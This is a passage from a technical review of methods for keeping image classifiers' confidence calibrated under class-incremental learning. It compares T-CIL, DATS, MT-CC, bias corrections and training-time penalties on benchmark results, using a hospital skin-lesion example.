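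T-CIL also works with other learning methods, though less reliably. The table compares T-CIL with no correction and with a temperature fitted on new-task data. EEIL is a replay method that also trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs, and WA rescales the logits of new classes after training.

| Training | CIFAR-100: none | New-task T | T-CIL | Tiny-ImageNet: none | New-task T | T-CIL |
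|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 27.7% | 16.3% | 5.7% | 32.6% | 19.4% | 8.1% |
| EEIL | 22.0% | 13.3% | 10.3% | 29.7% | 13.2% | 15.6% |
| WA | 8.9% | 5.9% | 3.9% | 11.0% | 13.2% | 11.4% |
| DER | 22.4% | 6.2% | 4.4% | 39.0% | 11.3% | 6.9% |

WA on Tiny-ImageNet is the only combination for which T-CIL gives a higher ECE than no correction, and the increase is smaller than the variation between runs. But when Hwang and colleagues divided Tiny-ImageNet into 20 tasks instead of ten, T-CIL raised WA's ECE from 10.1% to 19.6%. With EEIL on the ten-task version, T-CIL helped less than ordinary new-task scaling.

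The earlier method of perturbing validation images worked best for EEIL and WA on Tiny-ImageNet, with ECEs of 8.8% and 8.6%. But it is risky because it raised the ECE above 40% for the same two learning methods on CIFAR-100.

### Do altered images stand in for real ones?

T-CIL relies on the altered images behaving like real images of old classes. In Hwang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-100, the accuracy gap between new and old tasks grew from 38 to 60 points on real images, while the gap in error rate grew from 17.8 to 43.7 points on altered images. The altered images followed the trend but understated the gap by 16 to 20 points. The final temperature can still be about right, because it depends on the logits as well as the error rate.

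Serra and Buettner fitted one temperature with T-CIL and another on a calibration buffer of real held-out images, which allows a more direct comparison. The table gives the mean per-task ECE at the end of training.

| Dataset | No correction | Calibration buffer | T-CIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30.8% | 12.2% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.6% | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 38.1% | 14.5% | 10.5% |
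| Blood cells | 16.5% | 9.9% | 10.1% |
| Skin lesions | 16.5% | 14.3% | 13.1% |

Averaged over the tasks, T-CIL did about as well as real held-out data, which is strong evidence for the method on these benchmarks. On Tiny-ImageNet, its temperature was much higher than the one obtained from the buffer. Both temperatures gave a negative log-likelihood of 3.52, so T-CIL's lower ECE does not mean that its altered images were more realistic than the real ones. The higher temperature also harms calibration on the latest task more.

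T-CIL takes much longer than fitting the temperature on the buffer, because each search step alters the images, runs them through the network and fits a new temperature. Serra and Buettner measured 511 seconds over all CIFAR-100 tasks, compared with 24 seconds for the buffer fit. On the skin images, the times were 59 and 4 seconds. T-CIL's time is still short compared with training, so storage and privacy will usually matter more than speed.

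### Where the assumption breaks down

T-CIL always makes old images harder than new ones. If the old tasks are easier, the temperature will be too high. This could happen at the hospital, which starts with common moles and adds rarer lesions later. Suppose accuracy is 0.95 on the old task and 0.60 on the new one. The target temperature is then 9.9, and the search uses a large ε to reach it. If the same ε reduces accuracy on the old images to 0.45, overall accuracy on the altered images is 0.525 and T is 40. Confidence drops to 0.525, although the network's accuracy on unaltered images is 0.775. New-task scaling would give a confidence of 0.60, which is closer but still too low.

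Outside continual learning, too, a calibration set that is too hard can harm calibration as much as one that is too easy. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023) fitted a temperature on perturbed images and tested it on increasingly corrupted versions of ImageNet photographs. Compared with ordinary temperature scaling, this temperature reduced the ECE from 7.7% to 4.4% at the strongest corruption but raised it from 2.5% to 9.3% at the weakest.

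The ImageNet experiments in *MT-CC* suggest that T-CIL can overcorrect in this way when there is less forgetting:

| Replay images | Replay: no correction | T-CIL | iCaRL: no correction | T-CIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 30.0% | 13.5% | 22.9% | 6.0% |
| 10,000 | 22.5% | 7.7% | 17.9% | 6.8% |
| 20,000 | 16.4% | 10.6% | 12.9% | 9.7% |

As the memory grew, the uncorrected error fell, but the error after T-CIL rose at every step for iCaRL and at the last step for plain replay. One explanation is that the old classes became easier while T-CIL kept pushing their images just as strongly towards neighbouring classes. Knowing whether these networks were underconfident after the correction would settle the question, but *MT-CC* doesn't report this.

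T-CIL has a different problem with methods that rescale the logits of new classes, because it takes its step size from the new task. When *MT-CC* combined T-CIL with BiC, the linear bias correction from *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, the ECE on CIFAR-100 was still 27.5%. New-task scaling was worse, at 34.2%. This is probably because, as with WA on Tiny-ImageNet, the rescaling also changes confidence on the new-task images used for the fit.

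The new task may also be too easy to give a useful step size. If the network classifies every validation image correctly, the target temperature goes towards zero, the search returns a tiny ε, and the old images stay almost unchanged. The final fit is little better than one on the raw replay memory. This may be why T-CIL removed less than half the error on CIFAR-10 in both Hwang and colleagues' study and *MT-CC*. Each of those tasks has only two classes, which a network learns quickly.

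Dividing classes unevenly among tasks is not a problem in itself. In the *MT-CC* experiment that began with 60 CIFAR-100 classes, T-CIL reduced average ECE to 5.5%, compared with 21.2% for new-task scaling.

Before relying on T-CIL, the hospital could have a doctor label about 50 recent images from old tasks and 50 from the new one to compare the classifier's accuracy on each. Each estimate would have a standard error of up to seven percentage points. That is precise enough to confirm that old tasks are much harder, but not to detect a small difference.

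### When no images may be kept

If privacy rules forbid a replay memory, T-CIL cannot work either. The hospital then needs substitute data on which the network makes mistakes at the same rate, and with the same confidence, as on real images. Hu and colleagues propose this as the condition for two datasets to have the same best temperature.

New patients will continue to have the older kinds of lesion, and *PseudoCal* can use their photographs for calibration without labels. It has the network predict a class for each image. Then it blends pairs of images with different predicted classes, for example 65% of one and 35% of the other, and labels each blend with the predicted class of the dominant image. The network gets some of these blends wrong, and *PseudoCal* fits the temperature on all the blends as if their labels were true.

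The method assumes that the network tends to misclassify images near the border between two classes. Blending pushes such images across the border, so they count as mistakes. Hu and colleagues found that the method improved calibration even for a network with only 30% accuracy, but they tested networks adapted to a new type of image, not networks that had learned new classes in sequence.

Forgetting probably violates the assumption. If the network confidently classifies a vascular lesion as a dermatofibroma, it will probably classify the blend the same way, and the method will count that prediction as correct. The temperature would then be too low. *MT-CC* found that a continually trained network is most overconfident when its margins are large, which is where blending would reveal the fewest mistakes.

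**Generated images.** The hospital could instead keep only the names of the old classes and generate pictures of them. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (2024) used the language model GPT-3 to write descriptions of each class and the image generator Stable Diffusion to turn them into pictures, so the label of each picture was known from the start. Calibrating on these pictures consistently lowered ECE for models that match images to text, with as few as one picture per class when the classes were narrow.

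The pictures may not need to match later inputs exactly. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) used generated street scenes with different weather, seasons and cities to calibrate models that label every pixel of an image. When the real test images were taken in different conditions from the original dataset, this worked better than calibrating on real images from that dataset. Leaving rain out of the generated scenes made little difference to calibration on rainy images.

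Both studies used models that had finished training, so their calibration data did not have to reflect the effects of forgetting. Generated images can in principle reflect these effects, because the current network classifies them again after every task. But they would give the right temperature only if they were as hard for the network to classify as real photographs. A general image generator may produce realistic images of dogs but not of skin growths such as dermatofibromas.

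Training a generator on the hospital's own images is also difficult because the generator has to learn in sequence too. *Continual Learning of Diffusion Models with Generative Distillation* (2023) found that when a diffusion model learns old tasks from its own generated images, errors accumulate and the images become smooth and lose detail. The classifier might misclassify these images because they are blurred, which would make the temperature too high. If the classifier had also trained on them, it might instead classify them too well.

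*Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (2025) uses adversarially altered images in place of stored ones during training. It measures accuracy but not calibration, so whether these images would also work for fitting a temperature is an open question.

**Stored feature statistics.** A third option is to store a summary of each class's feature vectors. *EFC++* (2025) stores their mean and covariance, then retrains the last layer on artificial feature vectors drawn from a normal distribution with those values. Passing these vectors through the last layer could also provide logits for fitting a temperature, although *EFC++* does not do this.

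Storing a mean and covariance for each class can take more space than storing images. With 512 features, each class needs about 132,000 numbers, so 100 classes need about 53 megabytes, over four times as much as 4,000 uncompressed CIFAR-100 images. The advantage is that no images have to be kept, though the hospital would have to check whether its privacy rules also cover the means and covariances.

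The statistics become outdated when later training changes the features. In *Task-recency bias strikes back*, Rypeść, Trzciński and colleagues (2024) point out that the covariances change from task to task and propose a method that adapts them. Without such an update, the artificial vectors describe how the network used to represent a class, so their logits can differ from those of real images.

Retraining the last layer on these vectors would add the same bias as fitting the temperature on the replay memory. The layer learns to classify vectors from these distributions, so it will probably make fewer mistakes on new draws than on real images, and a temperature fitted on those draws will be too low. Stored statistics are most promising when only the last layer changes and the rest of the network is frozen, because the means and covariances then remain valid. The main remaining question is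 how closely a normal distribution matches the real features.

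## Using more than one temperature

Replayed Calibration and T-CIL both produce one temperature for all inputs. In the two-task example, no shared temperature suited both tasks. Giving each task its own temperature would solve this if the hospital knew which task an image belonged to. In class-incremental learning it doesn't know, so a method with several temperatures also needs a rule for choosing among them.

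### The cost of sharing a temperature

Serra and Buettner fitted a separate temperature for each task and found that the best temperature is lower for the most recent tasks. A single temperature that suits the average task is therefore too high for the newest one. On CIFAR-10, Replayed Calibration and T-CIL both greatly reduced the average ECE but raised the ECE on the latest task by more than seven points.

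The same problem occurs without any forgetting. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, fitted one temperature to ImageNet photographs from 76 domains, most of which were a type of image corruption at a certain strength. The network looked well calibrated on the pooled images but much less so on single domains. They then fitted a temperature for each domain and used linear regression to predict the temperature from an image's feature vector, so new images don't need a domain label. For one network on microscope images of cells, this reduced the average ECE per domain from 9.8% to 2.9%, and from 13.8% to 5.3% on domains absent from the calibration data.

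Blur or a different microscope changes the features in ways that a regression can detect. Forgetting makes these changes harder to detect, because the network may now represent an old-task image much like one from a newer class.

### Choosing a temperature by distance from the current task

DATS, Serra and Buettner's method, estimates how far a set of test images lies from the newest task and raises the temperature with that distance. It needs a calibration buffer and works as follows:

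1. Average the feature vectors of each class. The result is the class's prototype. Prototypes of current classes come from the new-task validation set, and prototypes of all classes seen so far come from the buffer.
2. Compute each buffer class's distance to the nearest current class, as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two prototypes. Rescale these distances to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Fit the temperature as a linear function of distance, using the labelled examples in the buffer.
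4. At test time, match every test image to its nearest prototype. Keep the most frequent classes until they cover at least 60% of the images, and average their distances.
5. Compute one temperature from this average and apply it to the whole test set.

The function in step 3 is

T(d_c) = w_c × d_c + T_base

where d_c is the distance of class c, w_c its weight and T_base the temperature at distance zero. Classes of the current task have distances near zero, so they all get roughly T_base. Each older class has its own weight, and the fit can therefore give it almost any temperature. The paper does not explain which weight applies in step 5, where the test set has a distance but no single class.

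Suppose, in a simplified version with one shared weight, that the hospital has just added dermatofibromas, and the distances are 0 for dermatofibroma, 0.6 for vascular lesion and 1 for nevus. The fit gives T = 1.4 + 3d, where d is the distance, so the three classes should get temperatures of 1.4, 3.2 and 4.4. The hospital then tests 100 images of vascular lesions. Because of forgetting, only 50 lie nearest to the right prototype, while 30 lie nearest to dermatofibroma and 20 to nevus. Vascular lesion covers only 50% of the images, which is below the threshold, so DATS also keeps dermatofibroma. The average distance is then 0.3, which gives a temperature of 2.3. This is too low. With a threshold of 40%, DATS would keep only vascular lesion, and the temperature would be 3.2.

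Lower thresholds worked better in most of the experiments. On CIFAR-100, the average ECE was 6.5% with a threshold of 40%, 7.6% with 60% and 8.7% with 80%. The main results all use 60%, and the table compares them with the two single-temperature methods. The last three columns give the change in ECE on the latest task, in percentage points.

| Dataset | ECE: buffer, one T | ECE: T-CIL | ECE: DATS | Latest task: buffer, one T | Latest task: T-CIL | Latest task: DATS |
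|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.2% | 12.3% | 8.8% | +7.7 | +7.3 | −2.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.0% | 9.6% | 7.6% | +6.4 | +7.1 | −1.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 14.5% | 10.5% | 11.8% | +7.2 | +16.8 | −2.7 |
| Blood cells | 9.9% | 10.1% | 9.9% | +12.5 | +13.3 | +0.2 |
| Skin lesions | 14.3% | 13.1% | 12.5% | +14.8 | +9.6 | −1.9 |

DATS has the lowest average calibration error on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and it leaves calibration on the latest task about the same or slightly better on every dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, T-CIL has a lower average error but does much worse on the latest task. Serra and Buettner found the same pattern when they repeated the Tiny-ImageNet experiment with a 32-layer network. The average error was 10.2% with T-CIL and 12.2% with DATS, but calibration on the latest task got worse by 19.5 points with T-CIL and improved by 4.2 points with DATS.

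The medical results are less favourable to DATS than they look, because its ECE is lower than the single buffer temperature's on the newest task but higher on the older ones. On blood cells, the two methods have the same average ECE over four tasks, although DATS is 12.3 points better on the latest one. Its ECE on the other three must therefore be about four points higher on average. The same calculation for skin lesions gives a difference of almost six points on the two older tasks. On the three standard benchmarks, DATS beats the single buffer temperature on older tasks too, by nearly two points on average.

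Part of the improvement may also come from DATS fitting its parameters by minimising the Brier score, whereas ordinary temperature scaling minimises the negative log-likelihood. Serra and Buettner did not test a single temperature fitted with the Brier score. Such a fit might lower the average, but it is unlikely to explain the results on the latest task, where one shared temperature is too high whichever loss is used to fit it.

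Fitting DATS on CIFAR-100 took 54 seconds in total, about twice as long as fitting the single buffer temperature but a tenth as long as T-CIL.

### One distance for a whole test set

The experiments test DATS on one task at a time, so all the images that share a temperature come from the same task. DATS can therefore use information from the whole set that a single image does not provide. If half the images in a set lie near the vascular lesion prototype, the rest probably show vascular lesions too, and DATS can give them all the higher temperature.

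A hospital's images rarely arrive sorted by the training round in which their class appeared. Suppose that, in the two-task example, DATS has learned the correct temperatures of 1.36 at distance 0 and 9.9 at distance 1. It then receives a batch with equally many images from each task, and the classes it keeps have an average distance of 0.5. DATS therefore uses a temperature of 5.6, which gives every image a confidence of 0.67. Accuracy over the batch is 0.775, so the network is underconfident by about 10 points overall. A single temperature of 3.2, fitted on both tasks, would match the overall accuracy exactly.

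The hospital could instead treat each image as its own test set, so that the nearest prototype alone determines the temperature. If a forgotten vascular lesion lies nearest to the dermatofibroma prototype, it gets the lowest temperature, although the network is probably overconfident about it. Serra and Buettner acknowledge that the chosen classes may represent the current inputs less reliably when the data stream changes quickly, but they report no test on mixed batches or single images.

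DATS therefore suits users who receive images in groups likely to share a task, such as all the photographs from a clinic for rare lesions. These users may already know the task, and can then skip the distances and fit a temperature on that task's part of the buffer. Shihab and colleagues use this simpler design for sets of candidate answers. They keep held-out examples for every task, refit each task's threshold after every round of training, and assume that the task is known when the model is used.

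### Choosing a temperature for each prediction

*MT-CC*, whose name stands for "multi-group temperature scaling for continual calibration", works on single images and doesn't try to identify the task. A small grouping network sorts each image into one of two groups, each with its own temperature. Its inputs are all computed from the classifier's logits:

- the logit margin, because overconfidence grows with it after continual learning
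- the total probability on old classes and the total probability on new classes
- the full list of class probabilities from the softmax

A single linear layer turns these numbers into a probability for each group, and the image gets the temperature of the more probable group. For 100 classes, the layer has 208 parameters. Like ordinary temperature scaling, this method never changes the predicted class.

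Training uses the replay images that T-CIL has perturbed, divided into two halves. The first half trains the grouping network and the two temperatures together. A hard choice between groups jumps from one to the other, which gives gradient-based training nothing to follow, so the method mixes the two scaled outputs at this stage:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log [ g₁(xᵢ) × p₁(yᵢ|xᵢ) + g₂(xᵢ) × p₂(yᵢ|xᵢ) ]

Here g₁ and g₂ are the group probabilities for image xᵢ, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of its correct class yᵢ after scaling with T₁ and T₂. The loss falls when the grouping network assigns an image to the temperature that makes its correct class more likely. The grouping network is then fixed, each image in the second half is assigned to its more probable group, and ordinary temperature scaling fits the final temperature of each group. Because the halves are separate, the final temperatures are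 not fitted to the images used to form the groups. The next task starts from the current grouping network and temperatures.

*Beyond Probability Partitions*, an earlier paper by Yang, Zhan and Gan, used a similar design for networks trained only once. It trained a linear grouping layer with the same kind of mixed loss, also with two groups and a separate dataset for the final temperatures. Its motivating example was a network that predicts which half of the ten CIFAR-10 classes an image belongs to. After a flexible correction fitted on the test labels, the network was almost perfectly calibrated overall, but it was clearly underconfident on six of the original classes and overconfident on the other four. Grouping improved on a single temperature for all nine combinations of dataset and network, but never by more than 0.7 points.

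*MT-CC* adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = Σₘ wₘ × |accuracy in group m − average confidence in group m|

The weights wₘ are proportional to the square root of the group size and add up to 1. The penalty is needed because the main loss hardly distinguishes good groupings from bad ones. When the researchers slightly changed a trained grouping and refitted both temperatures, some versions had a loss within 0.1% of the best value but a test ECE more than 15% higher in relative terms. The penalty also keeps the groups from becoming too unequal. The smaller group held less than a fifth of the test images in 20% of cases without the penalty and in 4.4% with it.

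### How much does the second temperature add?

The experiments compare one temperature with two, fitted on the same data, which separates the effect of the extra temperature from the effect of the data. All numbers are average ECE with experience replay.

| Benchmark | New-task data, one T | New-task data, two T | T-CIL's images, one T | T-CIL's images, two T (MT-CC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 24.3% | 21.3% | 15.3% | 10.2% |
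| CIFAR-100 | 16.1% | 16.0% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 27.3% | 26.0% | 19.0% | 15.8% |

The choice of data matters more than the number of temperatures. On CIFAR-100, replacing the new-task data with T-CIL's perturbed images reduces calibration error by ten points, and adding a second temperature reduces it by another 1.5. Without those images, the second temperature makes almost no difference.

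Hwang and colleagues compared T-CIL with the best possible shared temperature, which they fitted on the test labels of all tasks. The two had similar errors throughout the sequence, so a better single temperature would help little, and further improvement has to come from a more flexible correction.

On ImageNet, *MT-CC* had a lower ECE than T-CIL for all three sizes of replay memory. With 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 stored images, its ECE was 12.6%, 7.3% and 8.4%, which was 0.9, 0.5 and 2.1 points lower than T-CIL's. For networks trained with iCaRL, it was 4.9%, 5.2% and 6.9%, or 1.1, 1.7 and 2.8 points lower. The gain was largest with the largest memory, where T-CIL had reduced the original error least. With the bias correction BiC on CIFAR-100, however, the second temperature reduced the ECE only from 27.5% to 26.7%, so it cannot correct a poor fit caused by unsuitable data.

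Using two groups helps only when some predictions need more correction than others. When a network was trained on all CIFAR-100 classes together, the grouping network put every test image into the same group, so the two-group method and a single temperature both reached an ECE of 0.87%.

Using more than two groups did not help. The ECE on CIFAR-100 was 4.5% with two, three or four groups and 4.8% with five, because the grouping network still sent most images to two groups. Choosing a separate temperature for every image did worse than using a single shared one, even with the same inputs as the grouping network. The table compares several ways of assigning temperatures on CIFAR-100, all fitted on T-CIL's perturbed images.

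| How an image gets its temperature | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| One temperature for all images | 6.0% |
| Yang and colleagues' grouping, based on feature vectors | 7.2% |
| A separate temperature for each image, predicted by a small network | 6.9% |
| Two clusters of similar images, formed without labels | 5.4% |
| Two groups learned by MT-CC | 4.5% |
| Two groups by true task (old or new) | 6.0% |
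| One group for each true task | 5.9% |

On CIFAR-100, removing only the logit margin from the inputs raised the ECE from 4.5% to 4.9%, removing only the penalty raised it to 4.8%, and removing only the two totals for old and new classes raised it to 4.6%. Each increase was about as large as the variation between runs or smaller. The two totals mattered much more on Tiny-ImageNet, where removing them raised the ECE from 15.8% to 19.5%, slightly worse than the 19.0% obtained with a single temperature. The grouping network could compute these totals from the full list of probabilities, but it apparently learns better when given them directly. Totals for two random sets of classes gave no comparable benefit.

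The method also depends on having enough images. On CIFAR-100, its advantage over T-CIL was 1.5 points with all 2,000 perturbed images, but about 0.3 points with 500 to 1,500, again less than the variation between runs. In another experiment, 100 images were enough to train the grouping network when it received the usual number of training steps and the second half of the data stayed at full size. The gain therefore probably shrinks with fewer images because the network gets too few training steps or because too few images are left to set the final temperatures.

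### Why true task labels barely helped

The last two rows of the table seem to contradict Serra and Buettner. If each task needs its own temperature, knowing the true task should help a lot. But giving every task its own temperature lowered the ECE only from 6.0% to 5.9%, and the learned groups did better without task labels.

The choice of measure explains part of this. *MT-CC* reports a pooled ECE, while Serra and Buettner report the mean per-task error. In the two-task example, a shared temperature already brings the pooled ECE to zero, so separate temperatures can improve only the per-task error. Separate temperatures can therefore greatly reduce the error within each task while reducing the pooled ECE only slightly.

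The fitting data are another weakness of the test, because Hwang and colleagues match T-CIL's step size only to the new task. How many of an old task's images the network then misclassifies depends on how close the neighbouring classes are, and may not reflect how much of that task it has forgotten. Temperatures fitted separately on such images may all be wrong in different ways. The results are consistent with this, since splitting the old images into their true tasks improved the average ECE by only 0.06 points over a simple division into old and new. Serra and Buettner, who used real held-out images, found clear differences among the old tasks. But *MT-CC* also used a smaller learning rate for the separate task temperatures, which may have kept them close together.

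After the second task, there is only one old task and one new one, so the two ways of grouping by true task are identical. Their ECEs were still 10.8% and 11.5%, so the fitting settings alone can shift the result by 0.7 points. Both errors are high for a network with a separate temperature for each task, and the learned groups reached 7.0% at the same stage with the same perturbed images. Some of the remaining error must therefore come from differences within each task, which a task label cannot capture. For example, predictions with small and large margins need different temperatures, and both occur in every task.

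### The newest classes can need the lowest or the highest temperature

The two methods also differ in which images they correct most. In Serra and Buettner's fits, the newest tasks had the lowest temperatures. After the tenth CIFAR-100 task in *MT-CC*, the group with the higher temperature contained most images of the ten newest classes, along with many images of older classes.

Both results can be right, because a network that has forgotten old classes assigns many of their images to new ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test images come from the new task and the network assigns 380 images to new classes, the share Huang and colleagues measured with replay. The accuracies in the table are illustrative.

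| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image comes from the new task | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Image comes from an old task | 900 | 310 | 34% |
| Network predicts a new class | 380 | 90 | 24% |
| Network predicts an old class | 620 | 310 | 50% |

Images from the new task are classified most accurately and need the lowest temperature, but images that the network predicts to be in the new classes are classified least accurately and need the highest. The grouping network receives only the classifier's output, so it has to group images by predicted class rather than by the task they come from. Larue found that late in training on CIFAR-100, most mistakes were confusions between tasks rather than between classes of the same task.

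This can make the network severely underconfident on the newest task. If the correction lowers confidence in all 380 new-class predictions to 0.24, the group is calibrated, but the 90 correct predictions on new-task images get the same low confidence as the 290 mistakes. The real effect is probably smaller, because the margin and the other inputs separate some of the correct predictions from the mistakes. *MT-CC* reports no ECE for single tasks after the correction, so the correction's effect on the newest task is unknown.

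Such a correction could still be right for the hospital. If only a quarter of the network's "dermatofibroma" answers are correct, a doctor should check all of them, including the correct ones. Calibration within each true task would require the hospital to tell real dermatofibromas from misclassified vascular lesions, which the network has failed to do. DATS can do better on the newest task only because it uses a whole test set from one task, which provides more information than a single image.

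A direct test of grouping by task would be to fit a temperature on real held-out images from each task, apply it using the true task labels, and report both the pooled ECE and the mean per-task ECE. Serra and Buettner fitted such temperatures but published only their values, not the resulting calibration errors.

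## Training the model so that its confidence stays reliable

All the corrections described so far are applied after training. But the training method determines how overconfident the network is to begin with, and a network that needs little correction depends less on having the right held-out data. Dongmin Kang and colleagues addressed calibration during training in *Confidence calibration for incremental learning* (2020). According to Hwang and colleagues, that paper deals mainly with confidence on the latest task, whereas most of the overconfidence is on older tasks.

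### Accurate learners can be badly calibrated

Hwang and colleagues measured the ECE of four learning methods before any correction. In the table, "sum" is accuracy plus ECE, which equals average confidence if the network is overconfident throughout.

| Training | CIFAR-100: accuracy | ECE | Sum | Tiny-ImageNet: accuracy | ECE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 56.5% | 27.7% | 84.2% | 32.0% | 32.6% | 64.5% |
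| EEIL | 60.6% | 22.0% | 82.6% | 37.4% | 29.7% | 67.1% |
| WA | 64.3% | 8.9% | 73.2% | 39.7% | 11.0% | 50.6% |
| DER (expanding network) | 70.0% | 22.4% | 92.4% | 46.6% | 39.0% | 85.6% |

DER is the most accurate of the four methods on both datasets, but it has the highest calibration error on Tiny-ImageNet. Compared with plain replay, it raised accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet by 15 points and average confidence by 21. WA raised accuracy by about eight points on each dataset and lowered confidence by 11 to 14 points.

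A classifier can keep its accuracy while its calibration worsens, because accuracy depends only on which logit is highest, while confidence depends on how far it exceeds the others. With two classes, a network whose higher logit always exceeds the other by 1 has a confidence of 0.73, while a network that makes the same predictions with a gap of 4 has a confidence of 0.98. If those predictions are right 70% of the time, the first network is overconfident by 3 percentage points and the second by 28.

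DER's frozen parts preserve the features needed to recognise old classes, but DER does not stop training from enlarging the logits. The network also grows with every task, and Guo and colleagues' results suggest that its size may add to the overconfidence.

As reported earlier, temperature scaling on new-task data alone reduced DER's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 6.2%, close to WA's 5.9%. DER also correctly classified six more images per hundred than WA, so a developer who can fit a suitable temperature after training has little reason to prefer WA for its low initial calibration error.

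The advantage depends on how DER is trained and which data the fit uses. In *MT-CC*, DER had an ECE of 17.7% on CIFAR-100 after new-task scaling, almost three times what Hwang and colleagues reported. The two studies used different second training stages and validation sets of different sizes. T-CIL's altered images also lowered the ECE in *MT-CC*, to 6.2%, and a second temperature reduced it to 4.1%.

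The pattern is different on CIFAR-10, where accuracy and ECE add up to between 92% and 96% for all four methods, although accuracy ranges from 66% to 78%. Average confidence hardly varied with the training method, and EEIL had the lowest ECE (15.5%) mainly because it was the most accurate.

### Repairing the bias towards new classes

WA's low error comes at least partly from a repair of the offset that unequal class frequencies give to new classes. The last layer of a network holds one weight vector per class, and the logit of a class is the product of this vector with the image's feature vector, plus any constant. After training on many new images and few old ones, the vectors of the new classes tend to be longer. WA, which Bowen Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2020, shortens them by a common factor:

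γ = (average length of the old classes' vectors) / (average length of the new classes' vectors)

This approach needs no held-out data. BiC, a linear bias correction, replaces each new-class logit z with αz + β and fits α and β on held-out examples of old and new classes. According to *MT-CC*, IL2M rescales the logits after training using stored statistics from earlier stages.

In the class-frequency formula, the offset is a constant added to each new-class logit (3.0 in the tenth-task example). BiC can subtract exactly this amount with α = 1 and β = −3. WA can only multiply, so it reduces large logits more than small ones.

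Suppose the old class in that example has a logit of 8.0 on two images. On the first image, the correct probabilities are 0.8 for the old class and 0.2 for the new one, but the offset raises the new class's logit to 9.6. Multiplying that logit by 0.69 lowers it to 6.6, so the model predicts the old class with the correct confidence of 0.8. On the second image, the correct probability of the new class is 0.8, and its logit with the offset is 12.4. Multiplying by the same factor lowers this to 8.5, so the model's confidence in the new class is only 0.63.

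The network is now underconfident on new-class images like the second one, but fitting a temperature on them would make its confidence on the first image less reliable. Raising 0.63 to 0.8 requires T = 0.38, which also raises confidence on the first image from 0.8 to 0.98. This effect could explain the earlier result that new-task scaling increased WA's error on Tiny-ImageNet.

EEIL addresses the same imbalance by adding a short phase of balanced fine-tuning after the main training. Like WA, it also trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs, but its ECE on CIFAR-100 is much higher. A plausible reason is that more training on the few stored images of old classes makes the network even more confident about them, whereas WA's rescaling of the weights adds no training. The methods also differ in other details, so the comparison does not isolate this effect.

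WA's error on CIFAR-100 stayed low, at 7.4%, when Hwang and colleagues doubled the number of tasks to 20. On CIFAR-10, with five tasks, the error was 19.1%. The memory for CIFAR-10 holds only 200 images, and shortening weight vectors cannot undo overfitting to so few examples.

Bias correction does not reliably produce a network that is easy to calibrate. On CIFAR-100, *MT-CC* measured the following errors after three kinds of correction:

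| Training | One temperature, new-task data | One temperature, T-CIL's images | Two temperatures, T-CIL's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEIL | 14.3% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| iCaRL | 17.9% | 8.6% | 6.0% |
| IL2M | 10.2% | 8.5% | 7.7% |
| BiC | 34.2% | 27.5% | 26.7% |

IL2M has the lowest error after new-task scaling, but EEIL has a lower error than IL2M when the fit uses altered images of old classes. The paper doesn't report these methods' errors before correction. BiC's networks may have been badly calibrated from the start, or the temperatures may have made them worse, as in the example above.

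### Penalising confidence during training

A more direct approach is to add a penalty for confidence to the training loss. Entropy regularisation, which Li and colleagues tested, uses the entropy of the predicted probabilities, H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The loss for one image with correct class y becomes

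L = −ln p_y − λH

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method works during normal training and needs no held-out data, so it suits continual learning in principle.

Li and colleagues added the penalty to fine-tuning, replay and DER++ on four benchmarks, but it had little effect. ECE fell in eight of the 12 cases, but never by more than 3.3 percentage points, and most changes were smaller than the variation between runs. With replay on Split CIFAR-100, ECE rose slightly, from 38.4% to 39.3%.

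The size of λ offers an explanation. Suppose the network classifies a training image correctly and all the wrong classes have equal logits. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives the lead m at which the penalty stops any further increase:

m = 1 / (λ p_y)

For replay on Split CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues chose λ = 0.025. At this value, the penalty lets the lead grow to about 40, where confidence is indistinguishable from 1. Even with their largest value, 0.1, the lead can reach 10. In a two-class problem, λ = 1 would hold confidence on training images to 0.78, but such a strong penalty might also slow learning. It would also apply equally to all images, although old and new tasks need different amounts of correction.

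### Replaying old logits

DER++ acts on the logits themselves. With z for the logits stored alongside an image, its loss is

L = L_new + α ‖z − h(x)‖² + β L_replay

where h(x) is the network's current logit vector for a stored image, L_new the ordinary loss on new images and L_replay the ordinary loss on stored ones. Li and colleagues used α = 0.2 and β = 0.8 on Split CIFAR-100.

The middle term penalizes growth in the logits. If later training stretches a stored skin image's logits from 3, 1 and 0 to 9, 3 and 0, confidence in "nevus" rises from 0.844 to 0.997. This lowers the ordinary loss if nevus is the correct label, but the squared distance between the old and new logits is 6² + 2² = 40, which adds 8 to the loss at α = 0.2. The network therefore tends to keep roughly its earlier confidence on stored images. This helps only if that confidence was reasonable, since DER++ also preserves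 any overconfidence in the stored logits.

The table compares both training methods with plain replay, before any post-hoc correction.

| Benchmark | Replay: accuracy | ECE | With entropy penalty: accuracy | ECE | DER++: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 91.0% | 3.8% | 90.7% | 3.9% | 92.7% | 2.0% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 40.4% | 38.4% | 40.4% | 39.3% | 35.2% | 36.5% |
| EuroSAT | 80.6% | 11.1% | 81.0% | 9.5% | 77.4% | 11.3% |
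| Atari | 29.3% | 48.9% | 29.9% | 48.7% | 32.4% | 12.5% |

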